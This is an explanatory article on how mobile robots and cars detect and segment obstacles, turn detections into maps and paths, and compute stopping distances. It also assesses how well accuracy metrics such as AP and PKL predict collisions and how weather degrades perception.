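# Safe navigation for mobile robots using object detection and segmentation: reliability limits and safety assurance

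## How does a robot turn sensor data into a path around obstacles?

Mobile robots, such as warehouse carts, pavement delivery robots and self-driving cars, are machines that move through their surroundings under their own control. To avoid hitting things, a robot needs a perception system, which consists of the sensors and software that describe what is around it. The core of that software is now usually a neural network trained on labelled examples to perform object detection, segmentation or both. Object detection finds objects of given classes, such as people or pallets, and marks each with a box, a class and a confidence score. Segmentation gives every pixel of an image, or every point of a 3D scan, a label such as floor, person or wall.

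Both tasks can fail in two ways. The perception system can miss a real obstacle, which can lead to a collision, or it can report an obstacle that is not there, which is called a false detection. A false detection more often leads to a needless stop, which is a nuisance in a warehouse and can be dangerous on a motorway.

Following one obstacle from sensor data to planned path shows where such errors enter and how much time remains to correct them. Suppose a delivery robot is driving down an office corridor at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, when a person steps out of a doorway four metres ahead. A car responding to a pedestrian who steps off a kerb goes through much the same stages, but at higher speed and longer range.

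### What the sensors measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. Its images are good for recognising a person but poor for locating one, because a nearby child and a more distant adult can fill the same pixels. A depth camera adds a distance at each pixel by comparing two views, projecting a known pattern or timing the return of light it emits. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light, which takes about 27 nanoseconds to return from a person four metres away. Its output is a point cloud, a set of accurately placed but fairly sparse 3D points without colour.

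Radar does the same with radio waves. The echo's frequency shift also shows how fast the target is approaching or receding, but radar measures direction only coarsely. An ultrasound sensor times a pulse of sound, which takes about 23 milliseconds for the same round trip, and detects an object somewhere inside a wide cone. Small indoor robots often combine a lidar that scans a single horizontal plane with one or more depth cameras. If the lidar scans at shin height, the person in the corridor appears as two short arcs of points.

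### From image to boxes

A typical detector takes one camera image and outputs thousands of candidate boxes in a single pass, each with its coordinates, a class and a score between 0 and 1. Most of them lie on bare wall and score near zero. Perhaps a dozen cover the person. The software then has to reduce the dozen to one, and *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) sets out the usual procedure, non-maximum suppression:

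1. Discard every box whose score is below a confidence threshold.
2. Keep the highest-scoring box that remains.
3. Delete every other box that overlaps the kept one too much.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no candidates remain.

Step 1 already decides a good deal. If the threshold is 0.5 and the person, half hidden by the door frame, scores 0.42, the box disappears and no later stage receives any trace of it. A lower threshold would have saved it, at the price of more false detections. (Average precision, the usual benchmark score, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds.)

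Step 3 measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes of equal height are each 60 pixels wide and one is shifted 12 pixels sideways, they share a strip 48 pixels wide and cover a combined width of 72 pixels, so their IoU is 48/72, or about 0.67. With a limit of 0.5, the lower-scoring box is removed, which is correct if both boxes surround the same person.

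This result is wrong when two people are walking almost one behind the other. *Weighted boxes fusion* (2019) notes that the procedure can eliminate one of two objects that are side by side. In the example above, it removes the box of any second person of similar size if that box is offset by less than 20 pixels, however confidently the network detected them. This may not matter much for the robot's immediate decision to brake, since one person is reason enough, but it matters a moment later if the person whose box was kept steps aside and the other does not.

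Newer detectors do not need non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes. *YOLO26* (Chakrabarty, 2026) reviews the documentation of one such detector, released by the company Ultralytics in January 2026. Its training pairs each object with exactly one prediction, so the network learns to output one box per object. Ultralytics reports that this makes it about 43% faster on ordinary processors than baselines that use non-maximum suppression. For safety, the steadier timing is arguably more important than the speed, because non-maximum suppression takes longer in crowded scenes, where delays are most dangerous. The detector still uses a confidence threshold, which involves a trade-off between missed objects and false detections.

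### From image to masks

A bounding box around a person with outstretched arms also contains a lot of empty corridor. Segmentation traces the person's outline instead. It comes in three forms, which *Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) defines using an older distinction between "stuff", which is shapeless and uncountable (floor, road, sky), and "things" (people, carts, cars).

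Semantic segmentation gives each pixel only a class, so two people standing shoulder to shoulder become one region labelled "person". Instance segmentation outlines each countable object separately but leaves out uncountable regions such as the floor. Panoptic segmentation, which Kirillov and colleagues proposed, gives every pixel both a class and an instance number. Pixels that share both belong to the same object, except in uncountable regions, where the instance number has no meaning. Semantic labels are enough to find where the floor is free, but the robot needs instances to predict where each of two people will walk.

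IoU also determines whether a predicted outline counts as correct, and Kirillov and colleagues accept a match only above 0.5. Because panoptic segments never overlap, two of them cannot both cover more than half of the same person, so each real object has at most one match. This rule is lenient for robot navigation, because a mask that misses a person's legs can still score well above 0.5, even though the legs show where on the floor the person is standing.

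### From pixels to metres

A box or mask gives an object's position in pixels, but the robot needs distances in metres to brake in time. With a depth camera, the conversion is simple geometry. If the camera's focal length is 600 pixels and a person appears 150 pixels to the right of the image centre at a depth of 4 m, the person is 150 × 4 / 600 = 1 m to the right of the camera's axis. *FOM-Nav* (2025), an indoor system for finding objects, converts every pixel inside a mask this way to produce a small 3D point cloud for each object.

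A robot without depth data can use the floor to estimate distances. A segmentation network marks the floor pixels, and the robot calculates where each pixel's line of sight meets the ground plane. Those points are free space. For a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, mounted 0.5 m above a flat floor and pointing horizontally, a floor pixel 75 rows below the horizon shows a point 600 × 0.5 / 75 = 4 m away. Free space ends where the floor mask meets the person's shoes.

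The formula is less precise at longer range. An error of one row shifts a point at 4 m by about 5 cm, but a point at 20 m by about 1.4 m. The formula also assumes that every obstacle touches the ground. The tip of a forklift's fork, 25 cm above the floor and 2 m away, appears 75 rows below the horizon, just like the floor at 4 m, so the formula places the tip 4 m away.

Robots with depth data usually sort points by height. *NORM-Nav* (2026), a system for small robots that follow rules of behaviour phrased in everyday language, removes ground points and points above the robot's maximum height, then projects the rest onto a top-down grid. Which points count as obstacles depends on the robot's height as well as the scene, so *AgniNav* (Zang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives its network the robot's height along with an image from a single camera. The network outputs the distance to the nearest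 relevant obstacle in each direction, much as a flat lidar scan would.

To make the training labels, Zang and colleagues took depth images, masked out the floor and kept the nearest remaining point in each image column below the given height. The common shortcut of using only the middle row misses low cables and overhanging structures. In tests, the wheeled robot completed 39 of 40 runs without a collision. A four-legged robot and a humanoid each completed 18 of 20, with one and two collisions respectively. Twenty runs are too few to estimate the true collision rate well, but the tests show that one network can work on three quite different robots.

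### Tracking

One measurement gives the person's position, but the robot has to link detections over time to determine whether the person is crossing the corridor or standing in it. A tracker predicts where each known object should be in the next frame, matches new detections to those predictions by distance or IoU, and corrects its estimate of each object's position and velocity.

A tracker needs several frames to estimate an object's velocity. At ten frames a second, a person walking at 1.2 m/s moves 12 cm between frames. If each position has an error of 5 cm, a speed computed from two frames is off by about 0.7 m/s, which is too much to tell a walking person from one standing still. Trackers therefore average over more frames, and many confirm a new object only after two or three consistent detections. This filters out false detections that last a single frame, but it also delays the response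 to a real person by two or three frames. Once a track is confirmed, the tracker can keep predicting the person's position for a while if the detector briefly misses them.

### The map

The usual meeting point for all these results is an occupancy grid, a map of small cells, each holding the probability that something stands there. Software stores that probability p as log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), so that 0 stands for even odds. In this form each new measurement is a plain addition:

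L(new) = L(old) + L(measurement)

A laser beam that ends in a cell is evidence of an obstacle there, so the robot raises the cell's log-odds of being occupied, typically by 0.85. When a beam passes through the cell, the robot lowers the log-odds, typically by 0.4. Starting from even odds, a single hit gives a 0.70 probability that the cell is occupied.

Now the person steps into a cell that the lidar has measured as empty since the robot entered the corridor. Many implementations stop L from falling below a floor such as −2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.12. From there, the first hit raises L to −1.15 (a probability of 0.24), the second to −0.30 (0.43), and the third to 0.55 (0.63). The planner treats a cell as occupied once its probability passes 0.5, which happens here on the third hit. At ten scans a second, that is 0.2 seconds after the first hit.

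Without the floor on L, fifty earlier passes would have driven the cell to −20, and the map would need 24 hits, which take more than two seconds, before the person counted as an obstacle. Some robots skip the probabilities in their short-range map and mark a cell occupied after a single hit, which is faster but lets stray readings through.

Building the grid involves other judgements. *CATNAV* (2026), a navigation system for small robots, flattens its 3D points by giving each cell the highest risk found at any height above it. It marks cells between the robot and an observed point as traversable, and leaves everything beyond sensor range unknown. Semantic labels can also rule out cells that depth data alone would leave open. *Vision-Aided Online A\* Path Planning for Efficient and Safe Navigation* (Kumar and Sandhan, 2025) combines semantic labels with depth data on a low-cost service robot,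 so that the robot avoids user-specified objects by type, whatever their size.

### The safety margin

A planner that treated the robot as a point would scrape its sides along every wall. Mapping software therefore inflates obstacles. ROS Wiki's *Inflation Costmap Plugin*, which documents part of the widely used Robot Operating System, defines the scheme in terms of cost. A cell that contains an obstacle has "lethal" cost. Any cell closer to an obstacle than the robot's inscribed radius (the largest circle that fits inside its outline) is equally out of bounds, since a robot centred there would certainly be in collision. Further out, the cost decays by the factor

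exp(−k · (distance − inscribed radius))

up to a set inflation radius, beyond which it is zero. Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters*, from the system's current navigation package, gives defaults of k = 10 and an inflation radius of 0.55 m.

For a round robot with a radius of 25 cm, these defaults create a narrow buffer around the person. When the robot's side is 10 cm from the person, the cost is 37% of its value at contact, and at 30 cm it is 5%. The planner must stay out of the inner zone, but it can accept the added cost of crossing the rest of the buffer if the route is shorter. The buffer also surrounds only what the map contains. By default, Nav2 does not inflate unknown cells, so the dark doorway from which a second person might follow adds no cost to the corridor beside it.

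### Choosing a speed and a heading

A robot usually plans its path at two levels. A global planner searches the grid for a route to the destination, often with the A* algorithm, which finds the chain of cells with the lowest total weight. A local planner then sets how fast the robot drives and how sharply it turns, many times a second.

The classic local planner is the dynamic window approach, which Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1996) describe in *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*. It searches over pairs of forward speed and turning rate, where each pair traces an arc across the map. It first restricts the search to the "dynamic window", the pairs that the motors can reach within a short interval. It then drops every pair from which the robot could not stop before the next obstacle on its arc. With a braking deceleration a and a free distance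 s, the forward speed v must satisfy v ≤ √(2·s·a).

Suppose the person has reached the middle of the corridor and the map shows 0.6 m free straight ahead. With a = 1.5 m/s², the speed limit on the straight path is √(2 × 0.6 × 1.5), or 1.34 m/s, so the planner rules out continuing at 1.5 m/s. An arc to the left with 3 m free would allow 3 m/s, which is faster than the robot can go. From the remaining pairs, the planner chooses the one with the highest weighted sum of progress towards the goal, forward speed and distance to the next obstacle. Whether the robot slows down behind the person or goes around them therefore depends partly on the weights, which an engineer sets.

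Fox and colleagues used this method to drive their robot RHINO among people at up to 95 cm/s, and methods derived from it are still in use. Nav2's *DWB Controller* grew out of work at Locus Robotics, a maker of warehouse robots, and lets developers add their own scoring terms. A newer option, described in Nav2's *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller*, samples many trajectories, improves on them from one cycle to the next and runs more than 100 times a second on a modest processor. At road speeds, a car's planner has to predict what other drivers and pedestrians will do over the next several seconds instead of treating them as fixed obstacles.

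### How early must the detection come?

The dynamic window's stopping rule does not account for reaction time. Suppose a person appears 1 m ahead of a robot moving at 1.5 m/s, which is below the rule's limit of 1.73 m/s for that distance. If half a second passes between the light reaching the sensor and the brakes taking hold, the robot travels 0.75 m before it starts to slow. It then needs another 0.75 m to stop but has only 0.25 m left.

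The full requirement has two parts. During the delay t the robot keeps its speed v and covers v·t. Then it brakes at a constant deceleration a. It comes to rest after v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which makes v²/(2a). An obstacle must therefore enter the chain at a distance of at least

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

| Case | v (m/s) | t (s) | a (m/s²) | Delay (m) | Braking (m) | Total d (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
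| Delivery robot | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Same, map lags by 0.2 s | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Car at 30 mph | 13.4 | 0.5 | 6 | 6.7 | 15.0 | 21.7 |
| Same car, slippery road | 13.4 | 0.5 | 3 | 6.7 | 29.9 | 36.6 |
| Car at 60 mph | 26.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 13.4 | 59.9 | 73.3 |

The delivery robot travels as far during the delay as it does while braking. For the car, braking accounts for most of the distance. Because braking distance grows with the square of the speed, a car at 60 mph needs more than three times the range of one at 30 mph. Each additional tenth of a second of delay, roughly one missed frame, adds 15 cm to the robot's stopping distance and 1.3 m to the slower car's.

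The neural network often accounts for only a small part of the reaction time t. Chakrabarty reports that YOLO26 takes about 1.5 milliseconds per image in its smallest version and 11.5 milliseconds in its largest on a server-class graphics chip. A robot's own computer will be slower, but much of the half second is still spent waiting for the next frame, confirming a track, updating the map, running the planner and building up brake force.

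The formula also assumes that the obstacle doesn't move. The delivery robot takes 1.5 seconds to stop, during which a person walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 2.1 m. To stop before they meet, the robot must detect the person from 3.6 m away, which is nearly the full four metres in the example. As a backup, many industrial robots have a separate safety-rated scanner that stops the machine when anything enters its protective field.

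Read the other way round, the formula turns a detection range into a speed limit:

v = √(a²t² + 2·a·d) − a·t

If people can emerge from a doorway 1 m in front of the delivery robot, it should pass that doorway at no more than about 1.1 m/s, however good its detector is. This is one reason developers specify an operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and lighting in which a robot is designed to run. All the terms of the equation depend on this domain, so a claim that a robot can stop in time is meaningful only if it states the operating domain. For example, a wet floor lowers the deceleration a, dim light shortens the range at which the detector finds a person, and a corridor lined with doors shortens that range even in good light.

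### Designs in use in 2025 and 2026

Small robots still commonly use a separate module for each step, as described so far. Larger networks that combine several steps have been replacing these modules, especially in cars.

Bird's-eye-view networks recognise objects and locate them in 3D together. They take images from cameras all around the vehicle and convert their features into a single top-down grid, where objects have positions in metres from the outset. Occupancy networks extend the grid upwards into small cubes called voxels. *SDGOCC* (2025), a road-vehicle design with cameras and lidar, labels each voxel as unknown, occupied or a member of a named class. An advantage over a list of boxes is that a load sticking out of a lorry, or an object that fits no class, can still be marked as occupied space. The network has to learn this from examples, and 3D labels are laborious to produce, so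 *From Binary to Semantic* (2025) starts with large amounts of data that record only whether a voxel is occupied, and adds the classes afterwards.

General-purpose vision models, trained on huge collections of images and text, can supply knowledge that a list of object classes does not contain. *CATNAV* uses one to find image regions that match a written description. *NavPatch* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to correct a small robot's map. The model can add a low cable that the geometric sensors missed, remove a curtain that only looks solid, or extend the keep-out zone around a traffic cone.

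In 50 real runs, the robot reached its goal 86% of the time, compared with 70% for a version that used only the current observation. The rate of false corrections fell from 68.4% to 40.7%, which is still high for a system that can delete obstacles from a map. These models are also slow. Waymo (2026) uses fast sensor fusion for instantaneous control of its cars and a vision-language model for slower reasoning about unusual scenes.

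In an end-to-end system, one network takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands or a path, with no separate list of objects in between. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such systems for cars. Waymo told Axios that it had tried pure end-to-end driving and found it "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". Waymo competes with all three companies, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it also has long experience of driving without a human at the wheel. For small robots, Zang and colleagues observe that end-to-end vision policies tend to fit one robot body and one camera position, and that even a slight change in camera tilt can require retraining.

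In practice the designs overlap. Waymo also uses a learned network to produce its path. A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows a "world decoder" that turns objects, sensor features and the vision-language model's output into driving actions. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a remaining difference, which is that Waymo's fast module breaks the scene into dozens of individual objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists safety validation during driving among the benefits of its approach. Explicit objects may help with this validation because checking a proposed path against the stopping-distance formula requires the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a network that outputs only a path does not supply.

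## What do accuracy scores say about safety?

The stopping-distance formula gives the range at which a robot must detect an obstacle, but not how often its detector does so. Developers measure that by running the detector on test images in which people have marked every object and counting its mistakes. The usual scores weight every object in every frame equally, which is convenient for comparing detectors but makes the scores a poor guide to how often a robot will hit someone.

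### Precision, recall and average precision

A predicted box counts as correct if it lies close enough to a real object, judged by IoU or by the distance between the two centres. Two ratios follow from the counts:

precision = correct detections / (correct detections + false detections)

recall = correct detections / (correct detections + misses)

Suppose the delivery robot's test images contain 20 people. At a confidence threshold of 0.5 the detector reports 18 boxes. Sixteen match a person, and the other two surround a coat stand and a poster. Precision is 16/18, or 0.89, and recall is 16/20, or 0.80. Other thresholds give other pairs:

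| Threshold | Boxes reported | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 16 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 24 | 18 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.3 finds two more people and adds four false detections, each of which could stop the robot for nothing. Average precision (AP) condenses the whole table into one number. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, define it as the precision at each threshold, weighted by the gain in recall since the one before:

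AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) · Pₙ

In this example, average precision (AP) is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.84. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. A robot uses only one threshold when it drives, so AP partly measures performance at thresholds it will never use.

AP also depends heavily on the rule for matching predictions to real objects. Ceccarelli and Montecchi ran nine detectors on nuScenes, a road benchmark. The best detector, which uses lidar, had an AP for cars of 0.72 when a prediction had to lie within 0.5 m of the real car's centre, and 0.89 when 4 m was close enough. A camera-only detector went from 0.12 to 0.80, which suggests that it found most of the cars but put them in the wrong place.

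Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) measured a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.60 for cars on nuScenes with BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar. In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues (2022) cite an AP of 90.2% for people in general images with a detector called FSSD. The FSSD score looks much better, but detecting people in general images is an easier task.

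The standard score for segmentation is mean IoU, the IoU between the predicted and hand-labelled pixels of each class, averaged over all classes.

Small objects barely affect this average. A post 5 cm wide and 1 m tall, standing 4 m from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, covers about 1,100 pixels, or 0.12% of a 1280 × 720 image. Suppose the test images contain 200 such posts and the network labels one of them as floor. The IoU for posts drops from 1 to 0.995 and the mean over 20 classes by 0.00025, but a robot that relied on this network alone would drive into the post.

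### Unequal mistakes with equal scores

A person missed at 5 m lowers recall by as much as a person missed at 80 m. At 1.5 m/s, the delivery robot reaches someone standing 5 m away in about three seconds. It needs almost a minute to cover 80 m, so it has hundreds of frames in which to detect someone at that distance. For a car at 60 mph, the person at 80 m is urgent too, because the car needs 73 m to stop.

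Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, tested whether the nuScenes detection score depends on which vehicles are missed. This standard score combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and velocity. The researchers deleted five vehicles at a time from the correct labels of nuScenes scenes, choosing them by distance in one series and by speed in another. The score stayed roughly the same whether the missing vehicles were near or far, slow or fast.

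The direction of an error also matters. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows two predicted boxes for a truck ahead, with the same IoU and the same position error. One box puts the truck closer than it is, so the car would brake early, while the other puts it further away, so the car might brake too late.

### Frames and encounters

Recall is the share of appearances in single frames that a detector finds, but a collision depends on the whole encounter. Suppose the delivery robot's detector misses people in 10% of frames, and the robot approaches someone standing still whom its camera first sees at 3 m. The robot has to respond by the time it is 1.5 m away. At 1.5 m/s and ten frames a second, the detector has ten frames in which to find the person.

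If a detector misses a person in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Suppose instead that the detector never detects 5% of people and misses everyone else in 5.3% of frames. Its average miss rate is still 10%, since 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10, but it now misses 5% of people in all ten frames, which is 500 million times as many.

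Real detectors make both kinds of error. In the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), Simon Burton of the supplier Bosch says a network might rate an object 83% likely to be a pedestrian in one frame and 26% likely in the next, almost identical frame. A tracker can keep following the object through a drop like that.

Kaul and colleagues found a case on nuScenes where BEVFusion missed the vehicle directly ahead for 38 labelled frames in a row, or about 19 seconds. At a recall of 0.60, the chance of such a run would be below one in 10¹⁵ if misses were independent. Some of these misses may have been misplaced boxes, because Kaul and colleagues count a car as missed if its predicted centre is more than 2 m off, and a planner might still have braked for such a box. Even so, it is clearly wrong to assume that misses are independent.

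Consecutive frames are seldom independent because they show nearly the same image. Si and colleagues calculate that accepting a pedestrian detected in at least two of three frames would raise the detector's score from 90.2% to 97.3%, but this assumes independent frames. In the example above, two-of-three voting would cut the share of missed people from 10% to 2.8% if misses were independent, but only to 5.8% in the mixed case.

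The encounter miss rate avoids the problem. It is the share of people whom the system has not confirmed by the time they come within stopping distance. Measuring it requires recorded sequences instead of separate images, and many more frames, because 10,000 frames with ten frames per person contain only 1,000 encounters.

### Weighting objects by danger

Several groups have proposed scores that count dangerous mistakes more heavily. Ceccarelli and Montecchi start from three quantities for each object around a car: its present distance d, the closest distance r at which it will pass if both keep their velocity, and the time t until it does. They turn each into a value between 0 and 1, using limits D, R and T that the developer chooses, and then combine the three into one weight, the object's criticality:

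κ_d = max(0, 1 − d²/D²), and likewise κ_r from r and R, and κ_t from t and T

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

With limits of 30 m for current distance, 20 m for closest approach and 8 s for the time until closest approach, a car 15 m away that will pass within 5 m in 4 s gets values of 0.75, 0.94 and 0.75, which combine to 0.996. A car 28 m away and driving off gets 0.13 for distance and zero for the other two, so missing the first car carries nearly eight times the penalty. The limits have to suit the vehicle, because with the distance limit D at 30 m, a person 1.5 m from the delivery robot and one 5 m away would get almost the same distance value (0.998 and 0.97).

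Safety-weighted recall is then the total weight of the detected objects divided by the total weight of all real objects. A matching version of precision weights false detections by how much they would disrupt driving. One weakness is that the numerator of recall uses the detector's predicted positions, so a detector that places cars too close gains weight that can partly offset a car it missed.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi tried 1,500 combinations of limits. With a matching distance of 0.5 m, the order of the nine detectors changed in 567 of them, and with 4 m it changed in 1,425. Many of the detectors had nearly equal scores before weighting. At 4 m, the leader had an ordinary AP of 0.889 and the runner-up had 0.886, and in one of the settings with the largest reordering the weighted scores were 0.926 and 0.929. Weighting can change the order of similar detectors, but these results don't show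 it reversing a large difference.

Other proposals change what goes into the weight. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, add an object's size and the damage a collision could do. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) drops hidden objects and those with little effect on the planned motion. It also measures errors at the corners of a box, because clearance depends on where an object's edges are.

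Kaul and colleagues express a miss as the braking it would demand, which needs no chosen weights. For a stationary obstacle at distance s, this is the stopping-distance formula solved for deceleration:

a = v² / (2(s − v·t))

With a half-second delay before braking, a car travelling at 30 mph would need to decelerate at 2.1 m/s² to stop for an obstacle 50 m ahead and at 4.9 m/s² for one 25 m ahead. The score for a missed obstacle is the highest deceleration needed during the miss. False detections are scored separately, by the speed the car would lose by braking needlessly.

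On two road datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below Kaul and colleagues' thresholds for critical errors. The true share of harmless errors is probably higher, because the calculation ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars above the threshold on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their scores to pick out cases to inspect, but advise against using them to certify a vehicle.

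### Measuring the change in the plan

Philion and colleagues leave the weighting to a planner. Their score, planning KL divergence (PKL), compares what a car would do with perfect perception and what it would do with the detector's output:

1. Train a network on recorded driving to predict where a car will be over the next four seconds, given a map and the boxes around it. The output is a probability for each cell of a grid, at quarter-second steps.
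2. Run the network on the correct boxes to get probabilities p.
3. Run it again on the detector's boxes to get probabilities q.
4. At each time step, compute Σ p · ln(p/q) over all cells, and add up the results.

A perfect detector scores 0, and higher values are worse. In a simplified example, the grid has two cells, "stopped" and "driven on". With the correct boxes, the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the probability of stopping falls to 0.1, the divergence is 1.76. If it misses a parked car and the probability falls to 0.88, the divergence is 0.002.

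To check PKL against human judgement, Philion and colleagues showed online workers pairs of flawed detections that PKL and the nuScenes score ranked differently, and asked which was more dangerous. The workers' choices matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses, although some of their comments suggest that they misunderstood the task.

PKL ranks good detectors quite differently from mAP. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. Across all entries, the two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. Among entries with an mAP above 0.45, the correlation was only 0.47.

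They also used PKL to examine the confidence threshold. For one lidar detector, PKL was 1.35 when the planner received every box for a car, 0.77 at a threshold of 0.3, and 2.61 at 0.9, where misses dominated. Developers can therefore choose a threshold by its effect on driving, as far as PKL captures that effect.

There are good reasons to doubt that PKL fully measures safety. At night, the best of the three detectors that Guo and colleagues studied closely fell from an mAP of 0.65 to 0.39, while its PKL improved from 0.65 to 0.25 (lower is better). They think the likely reason is that emptier streets make planning easier. A good PKL at night is therefore weak evidence that the detector would find a lone pedestrian.

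PKL also measures how much the plan changes, regardless of the consequences. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, give the example of a traffic cone. A falsely detected cone may cause a wide but harmless detour, which PKL penalises heavily. A misplaced cone may shift the path only slightly, which PKL penalises lightly even if the new path runs into the real cone.

In *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) tried to restore dangerous objects that the confidence threshold had removed. In one scene, their detector had found a bus but scored it below the threshold of 0.55. Keeping every high-criticality object regardless of confidence restored the bus and produced a visibly safer path. Across all the test scenes, however, a similar rule made PKL slightly worse because it also restored false detections.

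Li and Yang's own metric measures how much an error weakens the planner's preference for the right action. In one test, a car travelling at 14 m/s with gentle brakes needs about 30 m to stop for a stationary obstacle. PKL ranks a miss as worse the closer the obstacle is. Li and Yang's metric ranks a miss at 30 m as worse than one at 20 m, because at 20 m the car would crash even if it detected the obstacle, though less severely. With stronger brakes, the car's stopping distance falls to about 20 m, and so does the range at which a miss could determine whether it crashes.

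Every metric of this type depends on the planner. Li and Yang warn that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner, and that developers must first verify the planner. If the planner ignores people on the pavement, for example, the metric will not penalise a detector for missing them.

### Which scores track collisions?

The most direct test is to run different detectors in the same simulated car and count the crashes. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) reports this test for 16 lidar detectors. Liao and colleagues report a similar comparison from their earlier work, using a score based on whether each predicted box covers the real object as seen from the car and places the object no further away than it really is. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with collisions, with 1 as a perfect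 correlation.

| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AP or mAP | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| AP weighted by distance | 0.955 | – |
| nuScenes score combined with the coverage check | – | 0.925 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | – |

Safety-weighted scores did best in both studies, and ordinary AP did better than the planner-based score in the one study that tested both. This is some evidence against relying on planner-based scores alone, but it is not decisive. Schreier and colleagues used a single planner and measured the change in its path in metres, not as PKL. Their 16 detectors also came from only eight designs, each tested at two stages of training. A score can distinguish a half-trained detector from a finished one and still be no use for comparing two good ones.

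The link may be even weaker for complete driving systems. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* that errors on recorded data predicted driving performance in simulation even less well than earlier studies had reported.

A driving network with a higher accuracy score can also plan more paths that lead to collisions. Liao and colleagues retrained SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving network, with an added penalty for misplacing the near side of an object. Averaged over ten training runs, its nuScenes score fell from 52.4 to 51.5, but the share of planned paths that led to a collision also fell, from 0.111% to 0.078%.

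## Which obstacles and conditions cause misses?

Glare or fog that hides a pedestrian in one frame will probably hide them in the next ten, which is one reason misses cluster in consecutive frames. Knowing these causes helps developers decide which places and weather to exclude from a robot's operating domain.

### Light and weather

Each camera pixel measures light up to a fixed maximum. When a low sun pushes part of the image past that maximum, every pixel there reads pure white, so a person standing in that area has the same pixel values as the background. A shorter exposure restores detail in the bright area but turns the shadows black.

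In the dark, a camera collects too few photons to distinguish some obstacles from their background. The number of photons a pixel collects varies randomly by about its square root, so a pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a random error of about 1%, and one that collects 100 has an error of about 10%. The brightness of a dark coat may differ from that of the hedge behind it by less than 10%.

Fog droplets scatter light out of its path and stray light into it, so contrast falls exponentially with distance. If visibility V is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, then

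remaining contrast at distance d = e^(−3d/V)

In thick fog with a visibility of 50 m, a pedestrian 30 m away keeps about 17% of their contrast in a camera image. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its echo falls to about 3% of its clear-air strength. Droplets near the sensor also send back echoes. Raindrops and snowflakes are larger and further apart than fog droplets, so most lidar beams pass between them, but they leave streaks and spots all over a camera image.

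Dirt on a lens blocks the camera's view in the same direction in every frame. When a robot and a person are on a collision course at steady speeds, the person's bearing from the robot stays the same, so a speck of mud can hide the person until the collision.

To measure such effects, researchers usually corrupt a standard dataset by computer. nuScenes-C and KITTI-C are corrupted versions of two road datasets, with 27 types of corruption between them, each at five levels of severity. Researchers typically train a detector on clean data and test it on the corrupted copies. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports mAP on nuScenes-C, averaged over the five levels, for a camera detector (BEVFormer), a lidar detector (CenterPoint) and one that uses both (RoboFusion).

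| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.7 | 59.3 | 69.9 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 67.1 |
| Rain | 25.0 | 56.1 | 67.6 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 67.0 |
| Strong sunlight | 41.7 | 54.2 | 67.2 |
| Random noise in the camera image | 15.0 | – | 66.7 |
| Motion blur | 19.8 | – | 67.2 |
| Part of the lidar's view lost | – | 20.8 | 39.5 |

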